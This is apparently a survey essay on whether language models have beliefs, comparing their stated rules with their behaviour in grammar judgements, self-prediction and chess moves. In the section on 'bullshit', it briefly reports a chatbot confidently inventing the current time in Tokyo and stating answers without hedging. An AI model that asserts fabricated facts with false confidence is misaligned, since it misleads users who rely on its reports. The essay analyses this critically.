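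In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever defend the much stronger view that models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, knowledge and intentions. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT answers questions, and argue that answering implies knowing and that knowing implies believing. Someone who doubts that a model believes anything will probably also doubt that it literally answers questions, so the argument mostly shifts the dispute to whether it does.

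If a model's words have no meaning, it is puzzling that people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the words to an ant's trail that happens to spell a sentence in the sand, which a passer-by reads meaning into by pretending that an English speaker wrote it. They call this meaning "ersatz" and accept that it can lead to true beliefs. But pretence does not explain why chatbots answer questions about bats correctly far more often than chance, when the ant's trail is right only by luck.

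Ersatz meaning is enough for comparing what a model states with what it does. We can read "a queen cannot jump over other pieces" as an English sentence and check the model's chess moves against it. We would only have to stop treating the sentence as an assertion that someone is making.

### Knowledge at second hand

A related objection is that a model has had no contact with the things it writes about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot grasp what the messages mean because it has never seen the surface.

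Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, answer that much human knowledge is second-hand too. They borrow the philosopher Alexander Bird's idea that any knowledge can serve as evidence for more. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Kepler inferred from Brahe's observations that they move in ellipses, and Newton inferred his law of gravitation from Kepler's conclusions. Physicists know about quarks even though nobody has seen one. If the islanders report enough of what they know, the octopus may come to know it too.

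This answers the demand for direct contact well, but it does less to establish that a model has beliefs. Gomes and Shyam suggest that if a model keeps denying that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election, however often someone asks, we can say it believes that she did not. But a printed list of questions and answers would be just as consistent, and it has no beliefs. Gomes and Shyam also argue that what people have learned from AI systems about Go and protein folding must itself be knowledge, because people have used it to learn more. But doctors learn from thermometers, which have no knowledge, and a doctor's evidence is her own knowledge of what the thermometer reads.

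They restrict their claim to knowledge that sentences can express and accept that a language model does not know how to ride a bicycle. So even if they are right, Ryle's question of whether a model can apply the rules it states remains open.

### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, makes a more modest claim and sets a more demanding test for it. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. On this account, tacitly knowing a rule takes more than conforming to it, but the rule doesn't have to be written out as it would be in a database. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". To find out which rule it follows, if either, we have to learn how it works inside.

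Davies set three conditions, which Budding explains with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must stand for something, as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "Paris" do.
- **Causal systematicity.** A single internal mechanism must produce all the answers that depend on the same fact. A network that has memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately fails this condition, even if every answer is right.
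- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs about the same thing must share an internal feature that sends them all to that mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition, because they represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". (The opposite complaint is that a model encodes "bat" in the same way everywhere.) Budding relaxes the condition, requiring only that the representations be similar and that the network then process them in the same way.

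Budding's evidence comes from an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) edited facts stored in a language model, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The edits usually carried over to reworded prompts and mostly left unrelated facts alone. If the model had stored a separate copy of a fact for each wording, an edit would have changed only one of them. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread or affected other facts, and Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing other places in the model worked about as well, so the method may not locate where a model keeps a fact. The model, GPT-J, is also an early one.

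Causal systematicity is close to the counterfactual dependence that Broersen asks for, since changing one stored item changes many outputs. But those outputs were all text about the same fact. They suggest that a model's statements about the Eiffel Tower have a common source, but they don't show whether the model would also use that source when, say, booking a train ticket. Budding also gives a reason not to equate tacit knowledge with belief. People use tacit knowledge mostly for particular tasks, such as forming sentences, whereas a belief can affect almost anything they do.

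### What would count as a belief

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and their accounts send researchers looking for different evidence.

Interpretationists follow Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a thing as a rational agent in order to predict its behaviour. On a strong version of this view, a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. Shanahan accepts talk of a system's beliefs as harmless shorthand, as when people say a phone thinks it is in the car park, but does not take it literally.

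Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account of belief, in which believing something means being disposed to act, reason and feel in the ways typical of that belief. Someone can have only some of these dispositions, and then there may be no clear answer to whether they hold the belief. On representational accounts, having a belief requires an internal state that plays the role of that belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose that such states should be accurate, coherent with one another, uniform across subjects and used by the model.

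For the belief that a queen cannot jump over other pieces, the accounts would call for something like this:

| Account | Evidence for the belief | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationist | Assuming the belief predicts the model's answers and moves in new positions | The assumption does not improve the predictions |
| Dispositional | The model states the rule, follows it and objects when an opponent breaks it | The model recites the rule and does little else that fits it |
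| Representational | An internal state encodes the rule, and altering it changes the moves | No such state exists, or the model does not use it |

A system can count as having beliefs under one account but not another. An enormous table listing a good move for every position would satisfy an interpretationist who looked only at its play, but it would contain no state that encodes the rule.

### Predicting a model's choices from its beliefs

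In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the interpretationist standard on nine models. They used 500 cases from each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments with two possible results. Each model answered 16 separate prompts per case. In three, it had to judge how likely something was, and in the other thirteen it had to make a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

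Some of the decisions were three versions of the same problem. One prompt told the model to act if the probability p was above one third. Another told it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. The third offered a bet that won two points if the event occurred and lost one point otherwise. The average gain from this bet is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above one third. Anyone with a definite degree of belief who wanted only to maximise the average result would therefore make the same decision in all three.

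Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and linked it to every answer by a simple formula. For a yes-or-no decision, it was

log[P / (1 − P)] = α + β · log[z / (1 − z)], with β above zero,

where P is the probability that the model says yes. A higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely, and a large β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" abrupt. After fitting α and β on some cases, they took new ones, estimated z from part of a model's answers and predicted the rest. If the answers did not hang together, no single number could predict them.

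For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. For the best models, the answer to a direct question about probability provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the problem was framed as a bet. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models compared on this point.

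A simple program that calculates a risk score and compares it with a threshold would also fit the formula. An interpretationist can accept that such a program has a very thin kind of belief, whereas a representationalist would want to examine its internal workings. Each decision was also an answer to a single question, and Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks for future work.

Even so, the results cast some doubt on Broersen's explanation that a model's statements and behaviour agree because the people who wrote its training texts were consistent. Those writers may have taught the model how to assess kidney disease, but they had not usually written both an estimate and a decision for the particular patient it was given. The agreement in each case must therefore arise when the model processes that case. A single judgement might produce both answers, or two separate mechanisms might each process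 the case accurately and so tend to agree.

### Whose belief a statement expresses

If there is a belief about who the werewolf is, something has to hold it. Smolin and Wilder take three candidates from work by philosophers including David Chalmers (2025) and Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin (2026). The first is the network with its trained parameters. The second is an instance, which is the network together with the text of one conversation. The third is a persona, the character the network produces, such as a helpful assistant.

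Whether beliefs belong to the network or to its instances affects what counts as a contradiction. With suitable instructions, the same network will play an astronomer in one conversation and someone who thinks the Earth is flat in another. This does not show that the network has changed its mind, just as a novelist does not change her mind by writing characters who disagree. In Marcus's example, ChatGPT stated the rule about the queen in one conversation and broke it in another. That was a disagreement between two believers if beliefs belong to instances, but one believer acting against what it said if they belong to the network.

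To compare the network with its instances, Smolin and Wilder had two models, one from the Gemma family and one from DeepSeek, write five reasoning texts about the same case, then sampled several probability estimates after each text. The choice of text accounted for about half of the variation between estimates for the same case, so the parameters and the case did not completely fix the belief. Answers from a different instance still helped to predict an instance's answers, but other answers from the same instance usually predicted them better.

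So some of what a model appears to believe is common to all its instances, and some arises as it reasons. The experiment is also relevant to the question of separate mechanisms. The case and the parameters were the same each time and the reasoning text varied by chance, so systematic differences between the branches must come from that text. The text tended to move estimates and decisions together, so the two are not independent, at least when both follow the same reasoning. The experiment did not compare personas, but researchers could do so by asking several characters the same question and seeing which answers stay the same.

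### Vouching for a statement

Even a model with beliefs might produce statements that do not express them. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to chatbots. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

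DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, blames training on human feedback for teaching models to sound sure, since raters tend to prefer full and confident answers. A chatbot without a clock told a user that it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo, and when the user objected, it admitted that it could not know. DeVilling goes too far in claiming that the rewards encode nothing about truth, because raters also mark down errors they notice, and developers can reward answers that a program has verified.

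DeVilling gives a more useful example, in which a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if every answer reads "The answer is X", the reader can't tell that three in ten are wrong. The fault is then in the statements, and the model's internal state may be fine. This is a reason to ask for a probability, as Smolin and Wilder did, instead of relying on an unqualified statement.

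The idea that a speaker vouches for what she asserts also explains a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it often rains without my knowing. I can sensibly say the same of someone else, or of myself yesterday, but not of myself now, because asserting the first half presents me as believing that it is raining and the second half denies it. Something similar happens when a chatbot names the capital of France and adds that, as a language model, it has no beliefs. If asserting requires belief and the disclaimer is true, the chatbot did not properly assert that Paris is the capital.

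Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise that it is odd for someone else to state a claim and deny believing it. They turned 200 simple claims into sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", attributed them to a speaker named Robin and asked the models whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than harmless ones ending in "but that's okay", and more often than plain contradictions ending in "but it isn't". People rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order. Rewording the sentences generally did not make the models accept them more often.

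In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin is reading the first half aloud without claiming it is true, so the oddity should disappear. Acceptance rose by 40 percentage points without reasoning text and by 53 with it, compared with 15 and 6 points for the harmless sentences. The models were therefore responding to what Robin was doing with the words, not just to a familiar string.

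Zheng and colleagues then examined whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They asked each model what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said a given sentence. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow the rule

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, the last factor is zero and the listener should rule that situation out. In one situation, Robin has checked and found that a skywalk is safe, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't. Most of the models indicated that she would not then say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". But when they started from the sentence, they treated this situation as a possible explanation. With reasoning text, the four model families accepted 27% to 58% of the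 situations that they should have ruled out based on their own answers. Without it, they accepted 2% to 34%.

The reasoning text suggests another way the models may have reached the right answers. When the sentence came without context, 70% of the reasoning texts started from a rule, such as "sincere assertion implies belief", or from the name of Moore's paradox, and concluded that Robin made no sense. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, but they caution that reasoning text may not show how a model reached its judgement.

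None of this tests whether a model vouches for its own statements. Researchers could test that by comparing what a model states without hedging with the probability it gives for the same claim in a separate run. If the model asserts only what it believes, it should hedge or say it does not know when the probability is low.

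## Grammar: judging sentences and producing them

Chatbots explain English grammar correctly and also write grammatical English, so Broersen sees no visible disconnect between the two. But even if a model does both well in general, its judgment of a particular sentence could still conflict with what it would write. This is fairly easy to check in grammar, because researchers can calculate how likely a model is to write a sentence and also ask it whether the sentence is correct.

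Saying whether a sentence is grammatical is a metalinguistic judgement, meaning a statement about language. Making this judgement is easier than stating a rule. Most English speakers can tell that "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk" is wrong, but many could not explain why.

### Two ways to measure a preference

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature that makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk." *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) uses two methods to measure which sentence in such a pair a model prefers.

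The direct method compares the probabilities that a model gives to the two sentences. If S₁ is the grammatical sentence and S₂ the ungrammatical one, the preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

P(S₁) is the chance that the model would write S₁ if it generated text freely, so ΔDirect describes what the model tends to do.

The metalinguistic method puts both sentences in a prompt, numbers them 1 and 2, and asks which is better. Some models favour the answer "1" whatever the sentences are. Song and colleagues therefore asked twice, with S₁ listed first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂, and averaged the results:

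ΔMeta = ½ [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))].

For the sentences about the keys, a model might produce these numbers (all invented):

| Measurement | What the model gives | Preference for "are" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | log P = −24.1 with "are", −25.7 with "is" | 1.6 |
| Asked, with "are" listed first | "1": 0.70, "2": 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Asked, with "are" listed second | "1": 0.60, "2": 0.40 | −0.41 |
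| Average of the two answers | | 0.22 |

A direct preference of 1.6 means that the model is about five times as likely to write the sentence with "are". When that sentence came second, the model chose the wrong one, but averaging over the two orders cancels its bias toward answering "1". Both preferences are positive, so the model counts as correct by both methods.

### The dispute over asking

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) asked models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models did little better than chance on some tasks, tended to answer "yes", and often changed their answer when given the same sentence again. Sampling produces such changes whenever a model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), a follow-up that used the same measures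 of stability, found that ChatGPT-4 gave steadier answers than ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argued that asking a model about a sentence tests two abilities. The model has to distinguish good sentences from bad ones and report how that distinction applies to the sentence quoted in the prompt. Researchers can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and measure its probabilities for "is" and "are", or they can quote the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities either way.

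Hu and Levy tested six models in two ways, by asking them questions about grammar and by directly reading the probabilities they assigned to text. Reading the probabilities generally gave results that were as good or better, and the two methods diverged more as the question became less like continuing the text. They concluded that a model's wrong answers about grammar are not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammar.

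Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, then applied this to the 80 sentences, writing a partner for each to make a minimal pair and comparing the probabilities of the two. Accuracy was at or near the maximum for every construction except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People also did badly on that construction, getting 47.1% correct. The probability differences predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude.

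Hu and colleagues also found two problems with the original comparison. Dentella and colleagues had let the models answer freely but had made people choose between two keys. When the models got the same instructions as people, to reply "C" for correct or "N" for not correct, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but the oldest of the four. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a bias towards "no" when it replaced neutral A/B questions with yes/no ones, so such biases seem to depend heavily on the format. Some of Dentella and colleagues' marking was also debatable. They counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of their participants accepted sentences of this kind.

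With the new instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people by the original marking. The two older models, davinci2 and davinci3, stayed near chance, although their probabilities tracked human judgements well. Their answers therefore understated the grammar they used in writing, the opposite of the error in ChatGPT's answer about the queen. They resembled Ryle's boy, who plays chess correctly but cannot state the rules.

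### How often the two methods agree

Song and colleagues then compared the two methods pair by pair in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They took 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentences generated from templates, and 378 from examples published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They gave each model eight versions of the question, some about which sentence was grammatical and others about which one the model would be more likely to produce.

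Every model beat chance by both methods, and most were highly accurate. But the methods often disagreed about which pairs the model got right. Song and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of pairs on which the two methods agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was only about 0.25.

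For example, suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs and is right about 90% of them, both when asked and when its probabilities are compared. If the errors of the two methods were unrelated, the methods would agree on 82% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on 86.5%. The model would then get 100 pairs wrong when asked, and its probabilities would be wrong for only about a third of those.

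Song and colleagues suggest that models may use different knowledge to write sentences and to answer questions about them. This is plausible, but two noisy measurements of the same knowledge can also disagree often, especially on difficult sentences. Measuring how well a model's answers agree across two wordings of the same question would help tell these explanations apart.

Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better by the direct method, but larger models did better when asked. So asking does not always underestimate a model, at least as measured by accuracy. This qualifies the earlier finding of Hu and Levy, who tested mostly smaller models.

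### Testing for privileged self-access

People usually assume that they know their own minds better than anyone else does. If a model had this kind of privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. But a better match isn't enough to show such access. A large model's answers will fit its own probabilities better than a tiny model's simply because the two models know different amounts of grammar.

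Song and colleagues therefore looked for nearly identical models. The OLMo 2 family includes versions that the developers trained on the same data in a different random order. For every pair of models A and B, they calculated how strongly A's answers (ΔMeta) correlated with B's probabilities (ΔDirect), then checked whether the correlation was higher when A and B were the same model. They focused on 294 minimal pairs that were hard enough for the models to disagree about.

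Models that were more alike tended to predict each other better, so their answers carried information about grammar. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model. Among the OLMo models, the answers had an average correlation of 0.145 with another model's probabilities and 0.134 with the model's own. When the researchers included all the minimal pairs, the figures were 0.362 and 0.363.

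Judging grammar may be an unusually demanding way for a model to report its own probabilities, so Song and colleagues also tried a simpler task. They gave models the start of a sentence and two possible final words, and compared the word a model said it would choose with the word it gave the higher probability. Some items were random strings of words with no correct answer, so two models could not match just because both were right. This should have made self-knowledge easier to detect, but again the models showed no advantage in predicting themselves.

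This fits Broersen's explanation that statements and behaviour agree because they share a cause, the training texts. It doesn't rule out a closer connection, because the experiment can detect one only where a model differs from others, and near-identical models differ little. Some studies train models to predict their own behaviour, but Song and colleagues did not, and they accept that larger closed models might behave differently.

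### More languages and newer models

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared the two methods in 101 languages. Their 121,305 minimal pairs all test agreement, for example between a subject and its verb. For the largest model they tested in each family, the average accuracy across languages was as follows (chance is 50%):

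| Model | Direct, before post-training | Direct, after post-training | Asked, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 85.6% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35 billion) | 83.5% | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 84.2% | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3 (30 billion) | 80.4% | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 80.9% | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| TinyAya (3 billion) | 76.7% | 74.6% | 54.8% |

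Llama 3's answers to questions about grammar suggested very little knowledge of it in most of these languages, although its probabilities favoured the correct sentence almost four times out of five. Chen and Jumelet call this difference the "inarticulate gap". Within the Gemma 3 family, the gap shrank as the models grew. In the seven languages with the most text online, it fell from 23 percentage points in the smallest model to 4 in the largest. Gemma 4 showed the reverse, doing better when asked than when judged by its probabilities. The gap therefore seems to reflect how well each model handles questions, not a fixed limit on what token prediction can teach.

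The models knew less grammar that they could articulate in the 36 languages with the least text online. Even by the direct method, the post-trained models in the table averaged 62.5% in these languages, compared with 94.5% in the seven with the most text.

Post-training lowered direct accuracy in every family. Gemma 4 gave "Many details remain to be worked out" a higher score than the version with "remains" before post-training, but a lower score afterwards. Part of this drop may come from the test, because Chen and Jumelet tested the post-trained models in a chat format, where an isolated sentence about unfinished details would be unusual.

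Reasoning text was also switched off, so it is unclear whether a model that reasoned first would give better judgements. Qwen 3.5 scores about the same by both methods, but it could still be getting different sentences right with each.

### Whether probability is the right standard

The comparisons so far treat a model's probabilities as the true measure of its grammar. Linguists have long warned against equating probability with grammaticality. In 1957, Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although hardly anyone would ever have said it. Leivada, Günther and Dentella raised a related objection in their answer to the 2024 critique. People can judge a sentence on its own, whereas the direct method needs a pair. If probability revealed grammaticality, they argued, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

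Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why there is no such threshold and why pairs work anyway. They treat every sentence as an attempt to express a message m, which the writer either carries out grammatically (g = 1) or gets wrong (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all m and g.

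Grammatical slips are rare, so the probability of a grammatical sentence S₁ depends almost entirely on how common its message is. A sentence S₂ that expresses the same message with one error also needs a slip, which has a small probability ε. This gives approximately

log P(S₁) ≈ log P(m) and log P(S₂) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c,

where c is a constant that allows for the many different slips a writer could have made. When we subtract one from the other, the message cancels and only the cost of the error remains.

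The message does not cancel if the two sentences mean different things. Suppose that an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less likely, but that people write about one moon 5,000 times as often as about several. "The moon emerge" would then be five times as likely as "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. (The numbers are invented, but GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, does give "The moon emerge" the higher probability.)

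Hu and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and bigger differences in probability went with bigger differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. For English, they also pooled all the sentences and compared random grammatical sentences with random ungrammatical ones. The grammatical sentence scored higher at most 75% of the time, even after they adjusted the scores for length and word frequency. Comparisons within pairs were right about 80% of the time.

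This answers the demand for a threshold, and it also weakens one reading of the low agreement that Song and colleagues found. Changing even one word usually changes the message a little, so some of the preferences measured from a model's probabilities will reflect meaning. A model that judged only the grammar when asked would therefore give some answers that disagree with those probabilities.

Models almost always write grammatical sentences, even though their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly. Hu and colleagues connect this to mathematical results about learning from examples. In 1967, E. Mark Gold showed that a learner who sees only examples of a language usually cannot work out exactly which language it is. But Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a learner can learn to produce new, correct sentences for any language on a countable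 list. So producing a language can, in principle, be easier than judging it.

### Grammaticality inside the model

A model might also represent grammaticality separately from probability. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using a model's activations at the last token.

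The probe also worked on subtler errors that linguists had collected, and it separated good sentences from bad ones better than probability did. One model's probe, trained only on English, scored a correct Swedish sentence above an incorrect one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. The probe was worse than probability at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones, which is expected if it detects grammar rather than plausibility. The probes' scores correlated weakly to moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47).

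Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the activations for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones and subtracted one average from the other:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical).

A new sentence is classified as grammatical if its activations, measured from the overall average, point in the direction of θ. The signal appeared at the word where a sentence became ungrammatical, but not at the word before. It also carried over from one kind of error to others, particularly in larger models.

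Li and Kim checked whether the probe was only detecting probability by fitting it to grammatical sentences that were improbable and ungrammatical ones that were probable. A probe that relied on probability would then label new grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, and vice versa. The probe's accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any model. Comparing probabilities within pairs still beat the probe by up to 13 points in small models, but the probe did slightly better in some of the larger ones.

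These results are evidence against the claim that language models have no notion of grammar beyond likelihood. Like other probe results, they don't show that the models use the grammatical information that the probes detect. Li and Kim mention other studies that traced subject–verb agreement to a few units inside the model, which is closer to the evidence needed to show use.

If models use the grammaticality signal when asked about a sentence, the low kappa has a simpler explanation. A model's answers would depend on that signal, while its writing would depend on a sentence's overall likelihood, which combines grammar with other factors. The answers could then accurately reflect what the model has learned about grammar but poorly predict what it will write. Comparing the answers with a probe's scores, pair by pair, would test this explanation.

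### Learning a language from a grammar book

All these models learned their grammar from examples of use. A harder test of stated knowledge is whether a model can use rules it has only read. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues put a grammar book for Kalamang, a recently documented language missing from the models' training data, into the prompt. The models could then translate between Kalamang and English, which seemed to show that they could use the book's rules.

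But a grammar book also contains example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the examples from the explanations, which make up more than four fifths of the text, and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the letters and words matched a reference translation.

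| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with a word-by-word analysis | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all of the improvement comes from the examples. This is clearest for translation into English, where adding the explanations to the plain examples slightly lowered the score. For translation into Kalamang, adding them raised the score by 3.6 points. The gain over examples with a word-by-word analysis was only 0.7 points, but that analysis also contains grammatical information. The explanations also helped when Gemini was given nothing else, though perhaps partly because they mention Kalamang words.

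The result resembles Ryle's pupil, who memorises every maxim and still plays stupidly, but it could also have other explanations. Translation needs vocabulary as well as grammar, and examples supply both. The book was written by a linguist for other linguists, so a human beginner might also get little from its explanations. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model by now, and it had to find the relevant rule somewhere in about 100,000 words.

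Grammatical information was more useful for judging sentences. Aycock and colleagues showed Gemini a Kalamang sentence and a version with its words in the wrong order, and asked it to pick the original. Gemini did up to 3 percentage points better with a list of the language's features, such as its rules of word order, than with the examples, and up to 8 points better than with the whole book. Adding the same list to the examples with a word-by-word analysis did not improve translation into Kalamang. Gemini could apply a stated rule to a given sentence more easily than it could use the rule to write one.

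## Chess: reciting the rules and making legal moves

A short program can settle whether a chess move is legal, whereas people sometimes disagree about whether a sentence is grammatical. The rules of chess fit on a page or two and are the same in every position. A player who has mastered them may play slowly or badly in a strange position, but should still play legally. If a model that can recite the rules makes an illegal move, it has clearly made a mistake, though the reason may be uncertain.

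### What a legal move requires

Most experiments describe a chess position in a notation called FEN. The main part of a FEN string looks like this:

`4r1k1/8/8/8/3N4/8/4B3/3QK3`

Each part between slashes is a row of the board, starting from Black's side. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares. Here White has a king on e1, a queen on d1, a bishop on e2 and a knight (N) on d4. Black has a king on g8 and a rook on e8.

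Suppose it is White's turn and a model proposes Qd7. The move is illegal because the queen would have to jump over the knight. Bc4 is also illegal, even though the bishop would move diagonally over empty squares and attack Black's king. The bishop is pinned, which means that moving it would expose White's own king to attack from the rook, and the rules forbid that.

To avoid such moves, a model has to know the rules, work out where the pieces are, and apply the rules to that position. The string does not state that the knight is on d4, so the model has to get this from "3N4" in the fifth row. It also has to read several other rows to see whether the queen's path is clear. An ordinary chess program stores the board explicitly, but *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that experiments are needed to establish whether a language model keeps track of it.

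Qd7 could result from a failure at any of these points. In principle, a few further questions would show which:

| Cause of the illegal move Qd7 | "Can a queen jump over a knight?" | "What is on d4?" | Would a list of the pieces help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not know the rule | Yes | A knight | No |
| The model has lost track of the board | No | Nothing | Yes |
| The model knows both but does not use the rule | No | A knight | Probably not |

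### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Pleiss and colleagues gave models three kinds of chess positions, 500 of each. The first kind were common positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second kind, the researchers played ten random moves for each side from the starting position and kept only positions not in the database. For the third, they placed the two kings and up to ten more pieces per side on the board at random. They gave the models each position in FEN and asked for the best move, with a justification of at most three sentences.

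The table shows how often the proposed move was illegal. (The GPT-5 figures use moves written as a starting square and a target square. The others use standard chess notation.)

| Model | Tested | Common | After random moves | Randomly arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | March 2026 | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | March 2026 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
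| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a common position and 17,000 on a randomly arranged one, but one in eight of its moves in the random positions was still illegal. Much stronger models have come out since these tests, and they may make illegal moves far less often.

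People seem less prone to such errors. In a 2023 experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan, experts and novices had to spot a certain kind of attack on the king. They took longer when letters replaced the usual chess symbols, but their error rates stayed below 1%. But that task was simpler, and Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on the positions from their own study.

Part of Claude's high rate comes from badly formatted answers, which the researchers counted as illegal. In 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude began reasoning in prose instead of answering in the required format and hit the 1,024-token limit. Without these cases its rate was 54.3%, though the remaining positions may have been easier.

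The researchers also never asked the models to state the rules. The study shows how often models break rules they can presumably recite, but it does not compare what a model says with the move it makes in the same position.

### When the king is in check

The random positions also contained far more checks, where the king of the player to move is under attack. There was a check in 54% of them, but in only 3.4% of the positions reached by random moves and 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check must move the king, block the attack or capture the attacker, so almost any move that ignores the check is illegal. Depending on the model, positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in random positions.

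The effect was largest for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. Its rates imply about 59 illegal moves in the 270 random positions with a check and only 2 in the other 230, so unfamiliarity alone seems to have caused very few errors. Only two of the 500 common positions contained a check, so they could hardly have revealed a weakness in answering checks. Unfamiliarity did matter for models without reasoning text. When its king was not in check, GPT-4o made illegal moves in 32.7% of the positions reached by random moves and 51.7% of the random arrangements.

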